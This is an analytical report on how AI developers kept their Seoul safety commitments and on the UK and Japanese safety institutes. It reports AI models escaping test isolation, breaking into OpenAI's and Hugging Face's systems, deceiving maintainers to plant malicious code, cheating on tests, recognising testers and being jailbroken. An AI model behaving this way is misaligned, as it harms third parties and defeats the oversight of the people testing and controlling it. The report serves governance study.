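*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that eight of the twenty signatories had not published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. The eight included all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai. The promise to publish had no qualifications and required little more than writing a document.

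The *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides a partial update. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, gathered evidence on nine AI companies, and seven outside experts graded them. Seven of the nine companies had signed at Seoul. By 3 June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, but Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not. The index does not cover the other six signatories that were missing frameworks in 2025, so between two and eight signatories were still without one in June, assuming nobody had withdrawn a framework. Mistral may have a framework that the public can't see, because it has signed an EU code that requires a similar document for regulators.

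The deadline probably prompted some companies to write a framework. More than half of the frameworks known by late 2025 had appeared that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). But EU rules were also approaching, and the companies at the frontier had started earlier. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December, as OpenAI (2025) noted in a progress report before the Paris summit. In Seoul, these two companies made their existing policies a commitment to governments.

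The quality of the frameworks varied widely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched its best-scoring peer on each criterion would have scored 54%.

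Low marks are not surprising, since nuclear power had decades to develop its practices, but the specific gaps matter more. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as large as pausing development. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. An outsider reading such a framework often could not predict what the company would do, or tell afterwards whether it had done what it promised.

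### An audit of the promises made to the White House

The closest thing to a systematic audit of the Seoul commitments is a study of earlier commitments made to the White House. In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in 2024. The Seoul text repeats these eight almost item by item in a list of "current best practices". Nine of the first 16 Seoul signatories had also made the White House commitments.

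Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three questions: whether the company had cybersecurity practices for the weights, had a programme to detect insider threats, and limited access to the staff who needed it. The researchers used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

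The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The forum may have helped its members comply, since it publishes guidance on doing so. But its members are also among the largest developers, with more staff to write reports and more press attention, so they might have scored well without it.

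Scores also varied widely between promises. Eleven companies got 0% for protecting model weights, and none got full marks. The average was 17% in the paper's summary but 22.9% in its results section, and the lower figure fits the individual companies' scores. Some of the eleven mostly use other companies' models and have few weights to protect, and a company may have good reasons to keep its defences secret. However, for each of the three indicators, at least one company's public documents were enough to meet it, so the others could probably have disclosed something.

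The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images. Half of the companies did not make models that produce either, and most of those companies passed automatically. The other eight averaged 84%.

All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with a government. Companies did most where complying was easy or helped sales, as the condition *c ≤ b + p × s* would predict.

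The study measured disclosure, so a company that did everything it promised but published nothing would have scored badly. It also lacked a baseline, so it can't show how much of the companies' good conduct resulted from the promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that, after six months, future signatories report what they have done for each commitment, including what they changed because of it.

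### Google and the late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known dispute over the Seoul commitments concerned Google's delay in publishing a model card (its equivalent of a system card) for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model, then its most capable, without a card on 25 March 2025, and within days opened it to users of its free chatbot. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, told TechCrunch in early April that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available.

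Google published a short model card 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. A longer version followed on 28 April and reported the results of tests for dangerous abilities, including hacking. It mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

In late August, some 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, accused Google of breaking its promise. Their open letter, which the campaign group PauseAI organised and Time magazine reported, called the release a dangerous precedent. The signatories objected to the delay and to Google's failure to say whether any government body had tested the model, and asked for a firm timetable for future safety reports.

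Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by UK AISI. But it told Time that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its public release.

Google's defence fits the wording of the Seoul commitments better than their purpose. Companies agreed to report a model's capabilities and limitations publicly, but the text sets no date for doing so. They also agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing risk, so a vague sentence about external testers arguably qualifies. They did not promise to let the British institute test models before release. But a safety report is much less useful a month after the public has started using a model. If "experimental" means that the report can wait, a company can postpone it by choosing that label.

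The dispute also shows that detecting a breach can make little difference. Journalists spotted the missing card within days, so *p* was close to one. The letter came four months after Google published the full card, and no government announced a penalty. A promise to publish test results on the day of release would have left much less room for dispute.

### How companies rewrote their own rules

Companies revised their safety frameworks repeatedly in 2025 and 2026. The revisions generally covered more risks in more detail but weakened the companies' promises about what they would do if a model crossed a threshold.

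| Company | Added or strengthened | Weakened or removed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside reviews of its risk reports | Its promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate |
| OpenAI | Plans to bring safeguards for training into the framework | Room to adjust requirements in response to competitors; persuasion no longer a tracked risk |
| Google DeepMind | Manipulation, misaligned models, and models in internal use | Earlier commitments to pause |
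| Meta | More detail on how it identifies risks; loss of control | Earlier commitments to pause |

Anthropic's change attracted the most criticism, because its original policy had been the model for the others. Zhang and colleagues report that in February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause, citing collective action problems. When considering a pause, it would now take into account what competitors were doing. This matches the last row of the earlier worked example, where a developer with a close rival would lose too much by waiting. Anthropic may well be right that stopping alone would achieve little if others carried on. But this was just as true when it made the promise, and a promise to stop is only needed when stopping would hurt the company.

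An expert who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". The policy director of METR, which had helped Anthropic write its original framework, feared a "frog-boiling effect" in which risk rises gradually without anyone deciding to accept it.

It is less clear that Anthropic broke the Seoul commitments. In paragraph IV, the signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. But they also agreed that their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", could evolve if they gave their reasons. A company that abandons the promise and explains why can therefore claim to be following the text. Stelling and colleagues found, however, that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and without a log of changes that would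 let readers notice.

By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. All three said that well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify, and none offered to stop first.

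The frameworks still affected some releases. In May 2025, after testing its new model, Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold in the company's policy. It took the more cautious option, much as the Seoul text intended, and released the model with the stronger protections the policy required, which made the weights harder to steal and the safeguards harder to get around.

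### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

The best evidence of restraint comes from OpenAI in the second half of 2026. During internal tests of hacking ability, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The tests required reduced safeguards, but nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

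On 7 August OpenAI concluded that another model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 18 August the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

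OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident, the evidence about Astra and the speed of its own research as its reasons. It wanted time to secure its research systems, extend its monitoring and gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended. The new monitoring used about 20% of the computing power of the work it covered. Staff were to pause any activity that triggered an alarm they could not dismiss within 30 minutes.

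OpenAI did pause work on Astra, but some training and testing continued in environments that met the new security standard. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level and would need stronger safeguards for release. By 11 September it was on sale as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had added safeguards before selling it, which the Seoul commitments allow if the safeguards bring the risk below the threshold, but only OpenAI's own assessment supports the claim that they did.

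A second pause followed within weeks. On 20 September a research model escaped from a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Its November paper, *Managing frontier AI risk*, described new controls, including a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

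OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped the model's October release. Saachi Jain, who led its safety work, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

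OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is in one respect better evidence of restraint than the pauses. OpenAI had to respond visibly to the break-in at Hugging Face, but few outsiders could have known that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed an internal test, so the company could probably have released it without an immediate scandal. However, OpenAI gave up less than it might seem by withholding the model, since GPT-6 Astra was already on the market and a replacement was only weeks away.

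### Why OpenAI held back

The Seoul promise explains little of this directly. OpenAI's August announcement refers to the company's own framework, which predates the summit, and does not mention Seoul. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework had committed the company to pausing at the Critical level, and that this was the first time it had done so. At most, the Seoul promise could have added some embarrassment if OpenAI had ignored a threshold that it had also promised governments to respect.

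Anthropic had signed the same text but said at the time that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. This suggests that the reasons for the pause were specific to OpenAI. Anthropic was not necessarily less careful, because its models and security may have been in better order.

The company's own interests explain more. A developer whose models break into its research systems can lose its data, and one whose models attack another company risks being sued and losing customers. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, particularly for businesses that want it to work unsupervised. The incident greatly increased *b*, the private benefit of being careful.

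Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, points to other pressures. Employees had resigned, former researchers had issued public warnings, and OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was short of computing power. The shortage does not explain the August pause well, because it came from heavy use of Astra, which OpenAI had not released by then, though it might have made a later slowdown easier to accept.

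Government pressure is harder to rule out. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release, and OpenAI's Sol model later faced similar restrictions. OpenAI therefore had good reason to expect that a serious accident would bring an order from the US government. The British and Japanese governments posed no comparable threat because neither had the power to order a developer to stop training. OpenAI did not give any of this as a reason, but a company would rarely say it acted out of fear of a regulator.

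Most likely, the accident made caution worthwhile, with American intervention as a background factor, and the framework helped OpenAI decide what to stop. This help was useful because, without a written threshold for hacking ability, executives would have had to decide during a crisis whether Astra was dangerous enough to justify a delay.

OpenAI does not think voluntary restraint is enough. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about coordinating a pause with rival laboratories. In its policy proposals, the company promised to work on voluntary industry standards "with or without government support", but it also asked governments to change developers' incentives so that safety could keep pace with capability.

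### From a published policy to a safer model

A company can publish a framework and ignore it, or follow it and still build something dangerous. Outsiders know a good deal about which frameworks exist, but much less about whether companies follow them, and very little about whether following them reduces harm.

Most of the evidence on whether companies kept the Seoul commitments comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic and Meta told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that they had put most of their frameworks into practice, while the institute's index lists those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. The institute says it can't verify such claims. It also found that OpenAI's leaders can override the internal group that advises them on safety, and that it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release against its executives' wishes, so how firmly such frameworks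 constrain a company depends on its leaders.

In November 2026 OpenAI let four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) begin assessments from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for a secure on-site workplace, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Assessors who can talk to staff and see internal records may be able to confirm that a test took place before a release. The Seoul commitments lack this kind of check. OpenAI introduced it voluntarily, and the commitments do not require OpenAI to continue it or other signatories to do the same.

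It is even harder to judge whether the policies make models safer. One useful test would be a human uplift trial, which compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help. The institute found no company that had run one on the flagship model it assessed. Without such trials, a developer may know that its model scores highly on questions about viruses but not how much the model would help someone trying to make a virus.

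The escape of 20 September is a reason not to treat good procedure as proof of safety. It happened about a month after OpenAI announced stricter isolation for its research systems, while the company was still moving work to the more isolated systems. The August measures may have limited the damage, but they did not prevent another escape. Eight days after the escape, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to document why a frontier training run is safe before continuing it. It said it was still working towards a full safety case with the rigour expected in aviation or nuclear power.

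## Testing by invitation: the two national institutes and what their tests changed

When a developer tests its own model and then decides to sell it, nobody independent checks the testing or the decision. The United Kingdom and Japan have each set up a public institute that could do so, but neither institute can require developers to submit their models. By the end of 2025, the British institute had tested more than 30 frontier models. It tested closed models before release only with their developers' agreement. The Japanese institute has worked mainly on guidance and testing methods.

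### How a model reaches the British testers

UK AISI gets much of its access through memorandums of understanding, written statements of intent that normally create no legal duties. *Our 2025 year in review*, by the institute's then director (Beaumont, 2025), reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere each have one with the British government that includes a commitment to work with the institute. The institute also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind, and in May 2026 it announced another with Microsoft, which covers tests of dangerous abilities and of safeguards.

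On 8 July 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that the institute received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The list does not include Meta, xAI or Mistral.

The institute can test an open-weight model without an invitation, because anyone can download it. In 2026 it found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But a test done after a model's weights are published can't affect its release.

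For a closed model, the developer controls the beginning and end of the process:

| Stage | Who decides | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model | UK AISI looks for models likely to match or beat the best, but the developer has to agree | Usually nothing at the time |
| Handing it over | The developer chooses the date and which safeguards to switch off | Sometimes, later, that the test took place before release |
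| Testing | UK AISI | The general method, without details of the most dangerous tasks |
| Reporting | UK AISI tells the developer and some government bodies | Whatever the institute chooses to publish |
| Release | The developer | That the model is on sale |

The government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the institute's influence on the last stage modestly, saying that the institute's findings help companies "make risk-aware deployment decisions". The findings also go to national security bodies and foreign governments. A developer can still sell a model that the testers think is too dangerous to sell.

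Developers give the institute deep access in some respects. They usually sell a model with filters that block requests for help with hacking, but they let the institute switch these off. Testers can then find out what the model could do for someone who stole it or got around its protections, whereas tests with the filters on would mainly show how good the filters are. The institute has also attacked the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own AI systems, which it could hardly have done without the companies' help.

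Accounts differ on how much the testers learn about how companies build their models. UK AISI claims on its website to have "privileged access" to companies' "development approaches". But The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Both accounts could be true if companies discuss their plans and safeguards but don't share their training data and methods.

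Test results also depend on how much time and computing power the testers have. In spring 2026, the institute's testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, but some safeguards take far longer to break. UK AISI found in 2026 that AI agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power. A developer that hands over a model a few days before launch may therefore get a reassuring result only because the testers ran out of time.

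The institute is well funded for a government tester. It has £66 million a year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities, whereas its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. Its roughly 100 staff, apart from senior leaders, earn at most £145,000, and many turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies.

### What the tests measure and what they can miss

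UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is the broadest public account of this work and covers language models released between 2022 and October 2025. The testers used question sets, long practical tasks such as writing a laboratory protocol, and simulated computer networks for AI agents to attack. They also had experts try to break safeguards, and compared how well people performed with and without AI.

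| What UK AISI tested | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks suited to an apprentice | Just over 10% solved in early 2024 | 50% solved in 2025 |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% solved in late 2023 | Over 40% solved by mid-2025 |
| Simplified tests of whether a model can copy itself to other computers | 5% success in 2023 | 60% success in 2025 |

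In one human uplift study, people without scientific training tried to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus. The Future of Life Institute found that no company had run this kind of study on its flagship model. Participants' odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high with a frontier model as with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have. Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out, but the study is still a far better measure of the danger than a model's score on a biology quiz.

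The institute aggregated its results in the Trends Report and did not compare named developers. A bank can't use the report to choose the safer of two models, and a company with weak safeguards faces no public pressure from the report. The institute separately publishes some results on named models, including Mythos, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The figures also went out of date quickly. The Trends Report found that the length of the hacking tasks a model could finish alone was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026, the institute had found that this length was doubling every few months and that the pace had increased.

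The institute's test results are better evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. An agent that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can, but if it fails, a criminal using the same model with more time, better tools or more computing power might still succeed. The institute acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do.

Models can also distort the results. In July 2026 UK AISI reported finding cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. Three months earlier, it had put an AI agent in a closed environment on its own research platform. Despite the staff's initial precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of the people running it. A model that can recognise its testers might behave better for them than for customers. The Trends Report found that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when told to,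 though there was no evidence at that time that they did so unprompted.

The institute told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that current methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

### Flaws fixed, releases unchanged

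There is reasonable evidence that the tests have led developers to fix safeguards. In 2025 the institute attacked OpenAI's and Anthropic's protections against biological misuse and found dozens of flaws, including universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. Beaumont credits this work with "concrete mitigations". Xander Davies, who leads the attacking team, told The New York Times that companies try to fix what his staff find and then report back.

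Anthropic gave a more specific account in September 2025, writing that one universal jailbreak found by government testers had prompted it to restructure its safeguards rather than just fix a single vulnerability. This is better evidence than the institute's own statements, because the company knows what it changed. But both sides benefit from describing the partnership as productive, and outsiders can't compare the safeguards before and after.

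The developers might have fixed some of these flaws anyway, because they employ people to attack their own models and private laboratories test the models too. The institute probably found some problems earlier than the developers would have, and its knowledge of weapons may have helped it find others that they would have missed.

In the Trends Report's most striking result, an expert needed 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading model as in another released six months earlier. This result has the same problem, because the institute does not name the models or attribute the improvement to its tests. Developers had other reasons to improve, including their own safety frameworks.

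The fixes have not solved the problem either, since UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. They are still worth making, because a safeguard that takes 40 times longer to break will stop many people who lack the skill or patience.

The evidence that British tests delayed or restricted a release is much weaker. When OpenAI paused work on Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it cited its own findings and security failures. Anthropic withheld Mythos because it feared what the model could do to computer networks. Neither company gave a British objection as its reason.

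| Model | What UK AISI did | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic models, 2025 | Found dozens of flaws in biological safeguards | Fixes, according to the institute and Anthropic |
| OpenAI's newest chatbot, spring 2026 | Broke its safeguards in about six hours | OpenAI received the results, but the outcome is unclear |
| Mythos, April 2026 | Published results on its hacking ability | Anthropic had already announced that it was withholding the model |
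| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Published a finding about unauthorised attacks in simulations | The model was already on sale |

The last row concerns OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September, the institute reported that the model made unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. News broke the same day that OpenAI had shelved it. The British findings could have reinforced that decision if OpenAI had seen them in advance, but the dates alone are poor evidence that they did.

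The condition *c ≤ b + p × s* would predict this pattern. Fixing a flaw usually costs a developer little and improves its product, so it has its own reason to do it. Delaying a launch can cost far more, and the institute cannot penalise a developer for ignoring its advice.

Published results can still help people other than the developer. If a hospital's security staff know that a model good at hacking is coming, they can fix their own systems sooner, even though they can't stop the company from releasing it.

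### Mythos and the Japanese institute

The institute's results on Mythos did reach such people quickly. It published them six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. The model had improved further at short hacking puzzles and significantly at attacks with many steps. One of the institute's simulations is a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. In spring 2026 the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster.

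British officials got early access to the most worrying model then in existence, and they could share what they learned with the intelligence and cyber agencies that work with the institute. Japanese officials had no such access, because no other foreign government body received the model. Britain also shares findings with foreign governments, so the Japanese government may have learned more second-hand than the public did.

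Japan AISI is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under METI, and has a different job from its British counterpart. It works across ministries, and its best-known products are its guides to evaluation and red teaming. In October 2025 it signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on evaluation methods. Neither institute can order a developer to submit a model.

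Japan AISI has also joined other national institutes in testing exercises. One in July 2025 tested, in nine languages, whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud. UK AISI led a separate part on hacking. The organisers were more interested in how to run such tests than in the two models' scores. There is no good public evidence that Japan AISI has tested a frontier model before release.

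In December 2025 Japan's ruling party called for Japan AISI to match the British institute, and the plan was for it to have about 200 staff. That would be twice the number The New York Times counted in London, though the two countries may count staff differently. More staff would let Japan AISI run its own tests instead of mainly advising others how to run theirs.

But hiring won't by itself bring Japan's institute invitations to test models. The British institute built its relationships with developers over three years, starting with Sunak's Downing Street meeting. It also has close links with security agencies whose knowledge is useful to developers. Japan would need to offer developers something that Britain and the United States can't.

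Language is the most obvious candidate. A safeguard that works well in English may fail in Japanese, and an American company may have few people who would notice. A developer that wants to sell to Japanese banks and ministries would therefore have a commercial reason to let local experts look for such failures. This would give Japan AISI access to models that companies intend to sell in Japan, but not necessarily to a model like Mythos that a company is withholding from the public.

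A developer may also have a legitimate reason to refuse outside testing of a model like that, because each additional tester increases the risk that someone will steal the model or that a test will go wrong.

### The British institute's own accident

On 28 July 2026 UK AISI's security staff noticed data leaving one of its testing systems in an unusual way. They found that AI agents had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet since 25 July, during a test of hacking ability. The staff stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the alarm, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

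The institute had tested seven models on two simulated networks, in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs an agent did something outside the test, and the staff counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and deceived people to get it accepted, but a maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of harm outside the test, but it admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because somebody was alert.

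Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, or 3%. These rates are a poor guide to how the two models compare, because the nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used material it had left behind.

The institute's own choices contributed to the accident. It had given the agents open access to the internet and switched off the developers' hacking filters, which was common practice in such tests. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task by the intended route. Nobody had told it to leave real people alone. But these mistakes don't explain everything, since an agent also misbehaved in some runs with the right instructions. The institute could not say for certain when the agent understood that it was affecting the real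 world.

Other testers had similar accidents that summer. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and a Meta model got onto the internet during a test by the security firm Irregular. Anthropic identified four incidents in tests built by an outside partner, in which Claude had internet access despite being told it had none. Anthropic plans to assess the transcripts of the British incident.

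UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and worked with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence body, on improvements. By 1 October it had tightened control over internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and revised how it designs them. UK AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could then resume most of its testing. It also planned to have METR review the incident.

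These changes are sensible, and the institute deserves credit for publishing an account that embarrassed it. However, the pause covered the weeks in which OpenAI began selling Astra, after rating the model Critical for cybersecurity. The institute could still run some simulations of Astra, but an outside check on the model's most dangerous abilities would have been particularly valuable then.

The accident also weakens a simple case for giving more public bodies access to unreleased models. Testers have to remove some safeguards to find out what a model can do, so they need security as good as the developer's. That standard is hard to meet for an established institute in London, and harder for one that is still hiring.

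### Late and refused access

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. The institute therefore lost access for a reason unrelated to its security. Kelly counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

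The American government then reversed its position, according to a Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days. The restored access could help with later models, but customers were already using these three.

An American official told Politico that reviewing models first had been the policy "with every new frontier model". This is hard to reconcile with what Narayan told Parliament in July, unless the British had normally received models after the Americans but still before the public. In that case, how long the British testers had would depend on how long the American review took.

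Journalists revealed these cases, as they did Google's delay in giving the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro. British tests have no published deadline, and neither the developer nor the government has to announce that a test was skipped. If the institute published the date it received each model, as in the earlier worked example, outsiders could spot late tests without learning the results.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in November that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to models before release nor disclosure of incidents. As a remedy, it proposed a legal power to obtain models, which belongs with the other proposals for binding law.

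### Trust and dependence

Supporters of the voluntary system say companies cooperate more fully with a partner than with a regulator. Beaumont wrote that developers keep working with the institute because its tests are rigorous and grounded in real risks. Developers have given it unfiltered models and let it attack their internal monitors. They might offer less to a body that could fine them for what it found.

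The other part of the argument, that the institute attracts talent because it has no legal powers, is doubtful. The institute has recruited people with experience at OpenAI and Google despite paying much less than they could earn in industry, and the New York Times reported that some described the job as a government "tour of duty". Public service and the chance to work on unreleased models would still attract people if the law guaranteed access to those models, and might do so more reliably.

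Critics worry that a tester who needs the company's permission will avoid offending it. The institute keeps much of its research private, and its decision not to compare companies in the Trends Report benefits the weaker ones. There may be good reasons for both, such as keeping dangerous details from criminals, but outsiders can't tell which findings the institute left out or why.

Still, some of what the institute has published was unwelcome to the companies it depends on. Its incident report named Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and described their behaviour in detail. It published its finding about Astra four days after Politico reported that OpenAI had been asked to withhold new models, when it had good reason to want OpenAI's goodwill. These examples make it hard to argue that the institute is simply afraid to criticise, though they don't rule out quieter forms of self-censorship.

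UK AISI depends on developers' cooperation because it can't require them to provide a model, allow more time for testing, or delay a release if it finds something alarming. Nor has it asked for that authority. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), UK AISI wrote that it was not seeking to mandate requirements, only to contribute to an industry-wide effort to improve standards.

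Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should rely less on early access. Several other national institutes and independent testers already use Inspect, its free software for running tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would also like the institute to help British testing companies meet a recognised standard, and to do more research on problems such as how to trace what AI agents have done. This would make the institute useful even when a developer refuses to share a model. It would not replace early access to the next model like Mythos, because a private testing company also needs the developer's permission.

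A law could guarantee an institute access to a model, and perhaps a minimum period for testing it. The informal help that developers now give would be harder to require by law, so any government that gives its institute legal powers will have to find a way to preserve that help.

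## Investigation and advice after harm: Japan's Article 16 compared with an enforceable UK law

Japan AISI has no power to demand a model, but the Japanese government can use Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act to ask companies for information and advise them. The United Kingdom has a much stronger law for illegal content on social media, the Online Safety Act, which Ofcom can enforce with fines. In January 2026, the Japanese government and Ofcom were both dealing with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People were using it to create sexualised images of real people and post them on X, the social network that xAI owns.

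### What Articles 7 and 16 let officials do

Under the official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), the state should collect information on AI trends in Japan and abroad. It should also analyse cases in which people have developed or used AI for wrongful purposes, or in inappropriate ways, and infringed citizens' rights and interests. A hypothetical example is criminals using a voice-cloning app to ring pensioners and pretend to be their grandchildren. The state should then consider countermeasures and, based on its findings, give businesses and others guidance, advice or information, or take "other necessary measures".

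Officials might therefore ask the app's maker how it checks that people have agreed to have their voices cloned, and then advise it to check more carefully. Under Article 7 the maker "must cooperate" with the government's measures. But if it ignores both the questions and the advice, the Act gives officials no further powers, so they cannot fine the company, search its offices or order it to withdraw the app. Legally, their advice is much like the administrative guidance that Japanese ministries have given for decades.

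Article 7 is otherwise broad. It covers anyone who intends to develop or provide AI products, so a developer has the duty even before it releases a model. It also does not distinguish between Japanese and foreign companies. This fits the advice of the December 2024 expert panel, which Jiji Press reported wanted a legal basis for requesting information from both.

The duty to cooperate is also worded more strongly for businesses than for universities, which only have to "endeavor" to cooperate. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, which drew on a machine translation, says businesses also need only make reasonable efforts. The official translation does not support that reading, though the difference matters less because neither duty carries a penalty.

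The Act also set up an AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and every other minister belongs to. It may ask private companies directly for cooperation if it finds this particularly necessary for its work. A company would find a request from the whole Cabinet harder to ignore than one from a junior official, but it could still refuse.

The law firm One Asia Lawyers Group advised companies in August 2026 not to assume they could ignore the Act. In its view, Article 7 is effectively the only one of the 28 articles addressed to companies, but guidelines fill in what the Act leaves out. These include the AI Guidelines for Business and a separate set that the Strategic Headquarters adopted under Article 13 in December 2025. The advice is sensible for a company that wants to stay on good terms with Japanese officials and customers, but the guidelines carry no penalty either.

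### No express power to name companies

The Act contains no "name and shame" provision, although some commentary describes this as its real sanction. The Future of Privacy Forum bases its account on Japanese news reports, which said the government would probably be able to publish the names of uncooperative companies in serious cases.

The government could argue that publishing a company's name counts as providing information or as one of the "other necessary measures" in Article 16, and nothing in the Act forbids publication. But the Act does not specify when ministers would name a company or whether the company could respond beforehand. A company deciding whether to answer an inquiry therefore can't tell how likely it is to be named.

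Ministers can also name a company at a press conference. They have done this with OpenAI and X, revealing that they had asked each to change something. Being named puts some pressure on a company, but less than an official finding that it had broken its duty to cooperate.

### Two studies in the summer of 2025

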